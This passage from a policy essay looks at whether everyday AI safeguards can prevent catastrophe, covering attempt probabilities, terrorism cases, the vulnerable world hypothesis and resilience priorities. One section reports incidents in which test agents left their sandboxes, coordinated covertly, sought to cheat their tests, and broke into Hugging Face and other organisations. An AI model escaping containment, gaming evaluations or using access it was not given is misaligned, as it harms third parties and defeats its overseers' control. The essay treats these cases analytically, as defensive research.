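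Her distinction between research and disclosure is harder to maintain if a laboratory cannot secure its findings. A stolen discovery could help an attacker long before hospitals and small companies have replaced their old cryptography. A pause therefore makes most sense for work that would turn a known weakness into a practical attack, since defenders already know they need to replace the vulnerable systems. It makes less sense for testing the replacement standards, because finding a flaw now could save organisations from switching to something unsafe.

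An agreement among three companies covers only the models they control. If another developer publishes an open-weight model that can find the same weaknesses, the agreement won't bind the people who use that model.

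## Can safeguards that contain everyday misuse prevent a catastrophe?

A safeguard can fail often and still be worth having if each failure does little harm. Spam filters miss some spam and banks miss some fraud, but people still use email and banks. Spam and fraud of this kind are nuisance-level misuse, which happens often but does limited, recoverable harm each time. Misuse is catastrophic when a single successful attempt causes mass death or damage that society can't readily repair.

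If criminals attempt a million frauds and 1% succeed, with a loss of $500 each, the total loss is $5 million, which banks could refund. The same success rate would be unacceptable for attempts to start a pandemic, because even one success could cause deaths that no compensation could reverse.

Even a catastrophe on this scale would usually fall far short of human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction also has to explain why people everywhere would fail to survive and recover.

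### The argument against relying on everyday safeguards

The argument has four premises.

1. Everyday safeguards let some attacks through.
2. They improve because people study the attacks that succeeded.
3. They deter people who want money or fear punishment.
4. A catastrophe takes only one success, and the person behind it may not want money or fear punishment.

If all four are true, a society could become very good at containing fraud and still be unprepared for a catastrophe.

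Everyday safeguards almost certainly let some misuse through. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help to someone posing as a terrorist. The test did not measure whether anyone could have used those responses to carry out an attack. How much such failures matter depends on how many people try to exploit them.

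### How small chances add up

If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, because all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The table shows this chance for a safeguard that stops 99% of serious attempts (p = 1%).

| Serious attempts | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One per decade | about 0.1% | 1% |
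| One a year | 1% | 9.6% |
| Ten a year | 9.6% | 63% |
| 100 a year | 63% | over 99.9% |

This safeguard has an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years if there is one attempt per decade, but about seven years if there are ten attempts a year.

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that attempts are independent. But attackers may learn from failure, and defenders may close the gaps that failed attempts reveal. A common-cause failure could also let many attempts through.

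For catastrophic attacks, nobody knows p or N with any confidence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success. It expresses more confidence that AI-related changes will raise the success rate than the other two. It assigns only moderate confidence to its forecast about AI-assisted planning and low confidence to its forecast about AI-assisted coordination between attackers.

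### Why averages from small incidents mislead

Everyday incidents, though plentiful, are a poor basis for estimating the danger from larger ones when losses are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme losses are rare but large enough to dominate the total. Wealth follows this pattern, so adding one billionaire to a group of 1,000 people can greatly raise the group's average wealth, whereas adding the world's tallest person would barely change its average height.

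Suppose that incidents become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage.

| Damage per incident | Incidents per decade | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 625 | $0.6 billion |
| $10 million | 125 | $1.25 billion |
| $100 million | 25 | $2.5 billion |
| $1 billion | 5 | $5 billion |
| $10 billion | 1 | $10 billion |

The largest incident causes more than half of all the damage. An analyst who studied a decade without it would estimate the average damage at $12 million per incident instead of $25 million. A safeguard that stopped every incident of $10 million or less would look excellent until the year of the largest loss, because it would prevent 96% of incidents. But it would prevent less than 10% of the damage.

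Deaths from terrorism follow a similar pattern. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, far more than any earlier terrorist attack. In 2013 the statisticians Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used the sizes of more than 13,000 deadly attacks to estimate that the chance of at least one on that scale between 1968 and 2007 had been 11% to 35%. The smaller attacks had therefore given some indication that such a large one was possible. The pattern is much less certain to continue up to attacks that kill millions, because there are no data at that scale.

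Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They think catastrophic harm from AI is hard to estimate mainly because analysts have not imagined many of the possible events and so cannot assign probabilities to them. They propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios and combining this with quantitative analysis. This can reveal gaps in a defence before anyone exploits them, but it can't replace real incidents as evidence of how often attacks will happen.

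### Who would attempt a catastrophe?

Fines, bans and lost income have little effect on someone who is willing to die or wants to kill as many people as possible. But such people still have limited time, money and skill, and most want their attacks to work.

CTC Sentinel's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology, and that many feared AI threats remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with results that are probably "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A preference for reliability favours familiar weapons, so a safeguard that makes an unfamiliar weapon less reliable can deter an attacker who doesn't fear prison.

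But AI could itself become a cheap and reliable tool. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) said that the global jihadi movement could no longer mount an operation as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, but that advanced technology had created equally dangerous threats.

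Most terrorists, but not all, prefer familiar weapons. The repeated-attempt calculation depends on the few who don't, and one group in Japan shows how much effort such people can make.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult with thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and released what it had produced in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died as a result. The anthrax it sprayed in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, and the neighbours noticed only a foul smell.

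The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands of others sought medical help after the subway attack. Both attacks killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped.

Part of the reason was incompetence. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, found that the cult had struggled with practical skills that its scientists could not learn from publications. Ordinary policing also helped, although it was slow. Police were wary of investigating a registered religion, and after the Matsumoto attack they first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. But on 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the cult got rid of most of its stock. It later made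 the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid within days, and the result was impure.

Hospitals limited the damage after the attack. St Luke's International Hospital in Tokyo received 640 patients that day and could treat some of them in its chapel, which had been fitted with oxygen outlets in case of a disaster. But many of its staff developed symptoms because they had no protective equipment.

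AI could weaken the first of these limits. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* relays a warning that AI could help non-state groups acquire biological agents sooner by troubleshooting failed experiments. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* adds that AI might help with dispersing a pathogen, which would otherwise be a major bottleneck. Police could still investigate a suspicious smell, and hospitals could still treat patients.

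### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. A review by the National Research Council found that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

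If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill and authorised access that most safeguards try to deny to outsiders. Deaths were limited mostly because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. It also helped that the attacker stated in the letters what they contained, and that thousands of people who might have been exposed took antibiotics. Postal workers had less protection because officials had assumed that sealed envelopes would not leak, and two workers at a Washington sorting centre died.

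The anthrax letters had much larger political effects than one would expect from the number of deaths. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that they greatly influenced the thinking of President George W. Bush and his war cabinet, at a time when senior officials were already pressing for attacks on countries such as Iraq. A frightening attack can lead governments to misjudge the next threat, so exaggerating a danger can be harmful, as can ignoring it.

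Two cases are too few to show how often such attacks will fail, but they suggest that several separate limits reduced the harm and that some of those limits were luck. A skilled attacker with a contagious pathogen would not have faced the two most important ones.

### What everyday safeguards still contribute

Someone planning a catastrophe still has to do many ordinary things, such as opening accounts, buying equipment, moving money and talking to accomplices. Banks, suppliers and AI companies watch these steps for other reasons. DNA synthesis screening, for example, can stop an order regardless of how many people the customer wants to kill.

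Suppose ten groups a year would seriously attempt to cause a catastrophe, and everyday safeguards stop eight of them early. If each attempt that isn't stopped has a 1% chance of success, the safeguards reduce the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 9.6% to 2%. That is a large reduction for safeguards that miss a fifth of attempts. But the eight groups they stop are probably the less skilled ones, so the real reduction would be smaller.

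Failed attempts can also give early warning. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes that the US and China share information about people who have tried to misuse AI models, including their methods and likely aims. Qi Haotian compares this to public health networks, in which laboratories and governments alert one another to outbreaks. But warnings help only if someone acts on them, and the Aum cult had been attempting attacks for years before the police planned their raid.

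Everyday misuse gives defenders practice too. A hospital that has recovered from ransomware knows how long it takes to restore its records, and an investigator who traces fraud rings can use the same skills on a more dangerous group. Routine work also tends to protect a team's budget and staff, which would be easy to cut if the team existed only to handle a very rare attack.

Safeguards against everyday misuse work best against attackers attempting a catastrophe when those attackers must use the same services as ordinary criminals and make mistakes along the way. They are least effective against a trusted insider or someone who can do most of the work privately with an open-weight model.

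### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of this problem in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can build a nuclear weapon from common materials.

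Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world with three features:

- Governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- No effective global government can solve problems that require countries to cooperate.
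- People have a wide variety of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

The repeated-attempt formula shows why the spread of a technology matters so much to his argument. Suppose one person in a million would use a civilisation-destroying weapon. If 10,000 people can make it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 1%. If a million people can make it, the chance is 63%.

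Bostrom considers several responses, including slowing the development of dangerous technologies. The most controversial is extremely effective preventive policing, which he illustrates with a device that everyone wears so that AI and human officers can monitor what they do. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that such surveillance would be good on balance, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it. Because almost everyone monitored would be innocent, even a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 800,000 people worldwide.

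Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for resilience, expect the opposite: that societies can usually spread defences faster than attackers can exploit a new capability. The disagreement is partly about facts. If an attack is cheap, immediate and impossible to defend against, resilience fails and Bostrom's argument is hard to avoid. If defenders can reduce the damage, the same invention may be a grey ball instead of a black one. A contagious virus, for example, is much less dangerous to a society that has vaccines and protective equipment. Bostrom's hypothesis is therefore a good reason to restrict the few capabilities for which no defence is in sight, but not to treat every dangerous capability the same way.

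The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which four researchers published in October 2026, assumes that a major terrorist attack using AI will happen and examines the mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that might have made it possible. It also describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur.

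Safeguards can improve before an incident, because an organisation can fix a mistake that a pre-mortem identifies. Falsifiable predictions are also better than vague warnings, since a wrong one can show which assumption was mistaken. But nobody can fully check predictions about the first attack until it happens, so defenders have to decide beforehand how much to spend on them. They should also avoid preparing only for the attacks that the researchers imagined.

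### Measures that limit the damage

Whether one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on what happens afterward. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four steps: the initial failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers, and the loss of any realistic way to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. Each step also gives defenders another chance to prevent the catastrophe.

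Model refusals, account bans and supplier checks mainly reduce how often attacks happen or succeed. Other measures put a cap on the damage.

| Measure | How it limits damage | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated backups | An organisation can restore data that an attacker has destroyed. | The attacker cannot reach the copy, and staff have practised restoring it. |
| Network separation | A break-in reaches only part of an organisation's systems. | The parts do not share passwords or administrators that would let the attacker cross. |
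| Protective equipment | Fewer people catch a disease, and essential staff can keep working. | There is enough of it before the outbreak, and people wear it properly. |
| Vaccines | People become less likely to fall seriously ill or die. | A suitable vaccine exists, or companies can make and distribute one quickly. |

The shipping company Maersk recovered from the NotPetya malware partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one office before the malware reached it. That office still had a copy of data Maersk needed to rebuild its network. An isolated backup would have preserved the data without relying on luck. It would not have helped if the data had been stolen, because restoring a copy doesn't take the data back from the thief.

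Equipment that prevents only half of all infections can still be extremely valuable because it works each time the disease might spread, whereas a DNA supplier that misses half of all dangerous orders is a poor barrier. Suppose each infected person infects three others. One case then leads to 243 new cases in the fifth round of infection (3⁵). If respirators and better ventilation prevent half of all infections, each person infects 1.5 others and the fifth round has about eight new cases. If they prevent more than two-thirds, the outbreak shrinks.

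Damage caps also work without anyone identifying the attacker or the AI model, and many help against accidents and natural disease. Organisations can test them directly, by restoring a backup or timing the delivery of masks, whereas it is very hard to measure how many catastrophic attacks a model's refusals have prevented.

However, they are expensive to maintain and seem unnecessary most of the time. The US used much of its stock of respirators in the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not fully replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. Stocks of existing vaccines may be useless against a new virus, and making a new vaccine takes time. COVID-19 vaccines were developed unusually fast, but regulators did not authorise the first widely tested ones until about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Damage caps also do little about what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent disempowerment,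 in which people gradually hand so much authority to AI systems that they cannot take it back.

### When no human chose the attack

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and turned off some safeguards to measure what they could do. Agents that were meant to work alone found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

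*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, but their messages show they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

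OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, its staff saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led investigators to the same kind of activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again the next day.

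Several things then limited the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, and it found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had slowed considerably by 12 July, largely because many of the agents' test runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified.

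OpenAI's own decisive alert came only on 19 July, after agents had also broken into some of its internal systems. OpenAI then began stopping the tests, and a day later it connected the activity with the attack on Hugging Face. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. These steps contained the agents effectively, but most came after the agents had reached another company.

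When Hugging Face investigated the attack, safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests to analyse the attack records because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The victim therefore benefited from the same kind of model that an attacker can use without supervision.

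Punishment and lost income could not deter the agents, but they could still influence OpenAI, which designed the tests and decided when to resume them. Isolation, monitoring and limits on credentials do not depend on an attacker's motives, so they remain useful when there is no human attacker. In later tests, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this probably exaggerates how well the monitoring would detect a new incident, because OpenAI had already studied this one.

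The sandboxes were also less separate than they appeared, because they shared a software service that the agents used to communicate and to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls for each security objective.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and its disclosure on 21 July quickly led to other discoveries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them, so they could not learn from them until Anthropic contacted them.

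In one case, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour, before the package registry's security system removed it. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, while an older one carried on. This is encouraging, but Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

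None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and ordinary security work repaired much of the damage. The agents also ran on computers their developers controlled, in tests that would eventually end. An agent built from an open-weight model and running on stolen or rented computers might have no scheduled end and no developer able to shut it down.

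## Which mechanisms should a resilience strategy build first?

No country can build every safeguard against misused or uncontrolled AI at once. DNA screening, respirator stocks, secure logins and fraud investigators draw on the same budgets, and some take years to set up. The strongest candidates to build first are measures that limit damage whatever its cause, and checks that still work when no AI company is monitoring the user.

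### Seven criteria

These questions help to put the mechanisms in order.

1. Do the conditions the mechanism depends on still hold?
2. Does it reduce catastrophic harm as well as everyday harm?
3. Does it work against someone who runs an open-weight model privately, and against AI that acts on its own?
4. How quickly could people build it?
5. What does it cost, and what does it do to liberty and privacy?
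6. Would private companies neglect it?
7. Can people test it before they need it?

A mechanism that once worked well is a waste of money if the conditions it depended on have disappeared. Catastrophic harm deserves extra weight because society may not get a chance to learn from it and try again. In the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of $5 trillion in harm, a measure that removed a fifth of the risk would be worth $1 billion a year. Open-weight models and autonomous agents need a separate question because many safeguards that rely on closing an account or threatening punishment don't work on them.

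Public money for resilience achieves the most where private investment is lowest. Bengio and colleagues note that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each organisation tends to invest too little in it. A bank that has to refund fraud victims already has a reason to hire investigators, but a small water utility may have no security staff. The Institute for Security and Technology is looking for ways to protect poorly defended operators whose failure could kill people, through its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, which runs until 10 December 2026.

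Testing matters because an untried safeguard can create false confidence. Staff can practise restoring a backup before an emergency, but courts cannot rehearse a lawsuit over a pandemic. Some effective measures, such as the constant surveillance in Bostrom's thought experiment, may not be worth their side effects.

### Adaptation buffers

How long a country has to build resilience mechanisms depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and reaching widely available ones. The buffer begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when attackers can do it.

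Toner was replying to people who want to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands indefinitely. She agrees that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks easier and that some people will attempt them. But like Bernardi and colleagues, she thinks falling costs make it harder and harder to enforce a ban on a fixed level of capability. She asks readers to imagine nuclear bombs that need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

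Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while, which delays wide availability. Researchers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning, for example by measuring in trials how much a model helps novices with the steps of making a biological weapon. Toner suggests using the time to train infrastructure operators, plan for recovery from major cyberattacks, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

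She also acknowledges limits to her argument. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, and she is pessimistic about society's chances. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of others misusing powerful tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

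### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months for cyberattacks. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a program functions, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In attacks on simulated company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. A long attempt cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which did not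 get as far.

AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it ran only a few kinds, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The results also cover only cyberattacks. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and the July results could not show how soon open-weight models would match them. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that this may take longer than the average lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a new open-weight model that helped with attacks without refusing, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. Defenders may therefore have more time than the average lag implies before open-weight models gain the most dangerous skills, but they should not count on more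 than a few months.

### Why the lag is not the time defenders have

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) warns against treating the gap between release dates as a head start for defenders. Some attackers may not need to wait for a public release, because they can steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or train a copy on its answers. Others may have to wait longer. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so many people who can download the model can't use it. Defenders are safe only once a patch is running on their machines, which happens after they receive a model and write the patch.

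Commey gives a formula for the chance that chosen defenders finish in time. Suppose they get a model early, for a window of τ years. They put protection in place at an average rate of μ per year, and attackers find an equivalent model at a rate of λ per year. The chance that protection comes before both the attackers' substitute and the end of the window is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The table applies the formula to a six-month window. An average time of three months corresponds to a rate of four per year.

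| Average time defenders need | Chance of success if attackers need three months on average | Chance of success if attackers need a year on average |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 49% | 73% |
| One year | 18% | 32% |
| Two years | 10% | 18% |

A longer window helps little when defenders are slow. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, the chance that defenders finish first never rises above 11%, however long the company waits. Helping them finish in three months would raise it to 49% within the original six-month window. The formula assumes that both sides work at constant rates, which nobody has measured. Still, the result is a good reason to fund the slowest defenders instead of relying on delay alone.

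Withholding a model can backfire. If a foreign intelligence agency can find a substitute faster than a small hospital can, the restriction hinders the hospital more than the agency. But it also hinders casual criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model, so whether restriction helps depends on which attackers are the main worry.

### Early access for defenders

Landolt and colleagues, at the German research centre CISPA and the University of Oxford, modelled what happens when an AI company gives defenders early access to a new model. In their game, the company chooses how long the head start lasts. An attacker then has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. A defender has to find the same flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. A better model makes each step except installation more likely to succeed in a given week.

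The model's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview imply these average times for a single flaw.

| Who has Mythos Preview? | Time until the attacker has an exploit | Time until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos to both sides speeds up the attacker more than the defender, so the exploit arrives about three weeks before the patch instead of one and a half. If only the defender has Mythos, the patch comes first.

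The full game gives a similar result. As both sides moved together from GPT-4o to Mythos, attacks became more frequent but the defender's losses barely changed. When the defender had Mythos and the attacker still had Opus 4.6, losses were 28% lower than when both had Mythos. With two flaws to fix, the best head start was 24 weeks.

The 24-week figure is much less reliable than the general conclusion. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of how quickly each model helps people attack or defend from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, instead of measuring it. They also assumed that attackers could not get the new model during the head start, although an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Mythos through a contractor. But when they varied the estimates, early access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs. The main reason for early access, that defenders have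 more steps to complete than attackers, is also realistic.

Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview before its public release. Mozilla used this access to make its 271 fixes to Firefox, reportedly about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. Like disclosure deadlines, early access works best for software with a well-staffed maintainer and automatic updates, such as Firefox.

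Anthropic also chose the partners, and it sells the model. Commey points out that restricted access protects a company's revenue and control whether or not it makes anyone safer. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by helping to choose who gets access, including small operators as well as large customers.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Finding more flaws helps only if somebody fixes them. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies. According to Commey, it will receive reports of flaws found with AI, check them, decide which are most urgent, and pass them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure.

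This could ease the kind of overload the curl project suffered. The White House said the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no figures on repair times. The time from a report to an installed patch would be a much better measure of success than the number of reports. Gold Eagle also needs strong security, because a central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to attackers and to government agencies that might prefer to keep a flaw for their own use.

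### Measuring a society's resilience

A government can't easily choose priorities without knowing where it is weak. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things for each type of risk. Vulnerability covers the conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what the country can use straight after a shock, such as emergency staff and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term preparation, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

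They tried the framework on Australia and found several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and screening of chemical and biological purchases. But there was no agreed standard for how resilient a country ought to be, so they couldn't say whether Australia was prepared enough. They also couldn't find a cybersecurity index with usable detail. The framework is therefore better at finding gaps than at giving a country an overall score. They came from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. They wrote in a personal capacity, but Microsoft sells AI products and has an interest in sharing responsibility for their risks with the countries that use them.

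Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reversed the framework in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* to ask what companies do for the society that uses their AI agents. They checked 21 public Microsoft documents against 16 indicators. Coverage was strongest in areas where resilience also helped to sell products, such as identity controls for agents and security software. It was weakest in areas where a promise might cost Microsoft money, including firm limits on dangerous capabilities, emergency shutdowns, public incident reports and help for people harmed by an agent's mistakes.

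Microsoft's documents can't show what the company does in private, let alone what the whole industry does. But one would expect this pattern from commercial incentives, and it suggests where governments may need to step in. The study's funders included Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports AI safety research.

### Published resilience agendas

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest list of resilience measures. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of over 30 governments and international organisations. The report groups measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, keep working during it, recover, or adapt afterwards. It found little concrete evidence about how well these measures work against AI risks, and many are new or have never been systematically evaluated.

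Funding is also small. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million for projects to protect society, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but only part of it is for AI resilience. The report does not recommend policies, so it doesn't rank the measures it lists. Staff from the main AI companies were among its reviewers, but the writing team had the final say.

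OpenAI's priority is to get AI tools to defenders. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* sets out five aims: wider access to cyber defence, coordination between government and industry, better security for the most capable models, continued oversight of their use, and help for users to protect themselves. It also offers support to local governments, community banks and the maintainers of open-source software, and lists $17 million in credits for using its models. Its Patch the Planet programme supports repairs by having experts check findings and help test patches. These are sensible ways to help neglected defenders, but they also bring OpenAI new customers, and a company that sells AI is unlikely to suggest defences that need less of it.

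The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is more worried about dependence on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming essential to power grids, transport and communications, while AI itself needs electricity, water and data networks, so a failure in either could spread to the other. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle to stop. They want operators to build in resilience now, before changes become too expensive. They raised similar concerns about large cloud companies in 2024, so they have an earlier argument to defend. But their point about timing is persuasive, because it is much easier to keep a manual way of running a water plant than to recreate one after the staff who understood it have left.

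Estonia has more practical experience with resilience than most countries. In 2007 cyberattacks disrupted its government, banks and news sites. Its doctrine of comprehensive defence gives public agencies, companies and volunteers a role in keeping the country running during a crisis. Volunteers in the Estonian Defence League's cyber unit help protect important networks. Under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg, the government also keeps copies of essential databases in a data centre there. Estonia promotes its digital services abroad, so it has a reason to describe them favourably. Its government designed these measures mainly with Russia in mind, but the copies in Luxembourg are useful whether a foreign army, a criminal or an AI agent has destroyed the originals.

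### Rating the mechanisms

The ratings in the table below are judgments based on the evidence for each mechanism. "Good" always favours building a mechanism early, so "good" under neglect means private companies are likely to leave the work undone. Where a cell has two ratings, they follow the order in the column heading.

| Mechanism | Conditions still hold | Everyday / catastrophic harm | Open-weight misuse / AI acting on its own | Speed | Cost and side effects | Neglect | Testing in advance |
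|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage-capping measures | Good | Fair / good | Good / fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Layered defence | Fair | Good / good | Fair / good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Authentication | Fair | Good / fair | Good / fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Anti-abuse teams | Fair | Good / fair | Fair / fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Liability | Fair | Good / poor | Poor / fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
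| Norms | Fair | Fair / fair | Poor / fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Insurance | Poor | Fair / poor | Poor / poor | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Reputation | Poor | Fair / poor | Poor / poor | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because being quick and cheap doesn't make up for being useless in a catastrophe. Measures that cap damage come first mainly because they work without anyone identifying the attacker or the model, and because few companies will pay for equipment that mostly protects other people. Their main weakness is that some, such as new vaccines, take a long time to develop.

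Layered defence is a way of arranging safeguards rather than something a government can buy. It ranks high on the assumption that the layers fail for different reasons.

Authentication and anti-abuse teams come next because much of what they need already exists, and the remaining work is often getting the slowest organisations to use it. Liability is slower to take effect and weak against catastrophes, but it can make companies pay for the other mechanisms. Norms cost little and may restrain the few companies that build the most capable models. Insurance and reputation are still worth having for everyday harm, but public money would probably achieve more elsewhere.

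Some of these ratings could change quickly. For example, a widely available personhood credential would improve reputation systems, and an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would make restraint among a few companies less valuable.

### How the order changes with the threat

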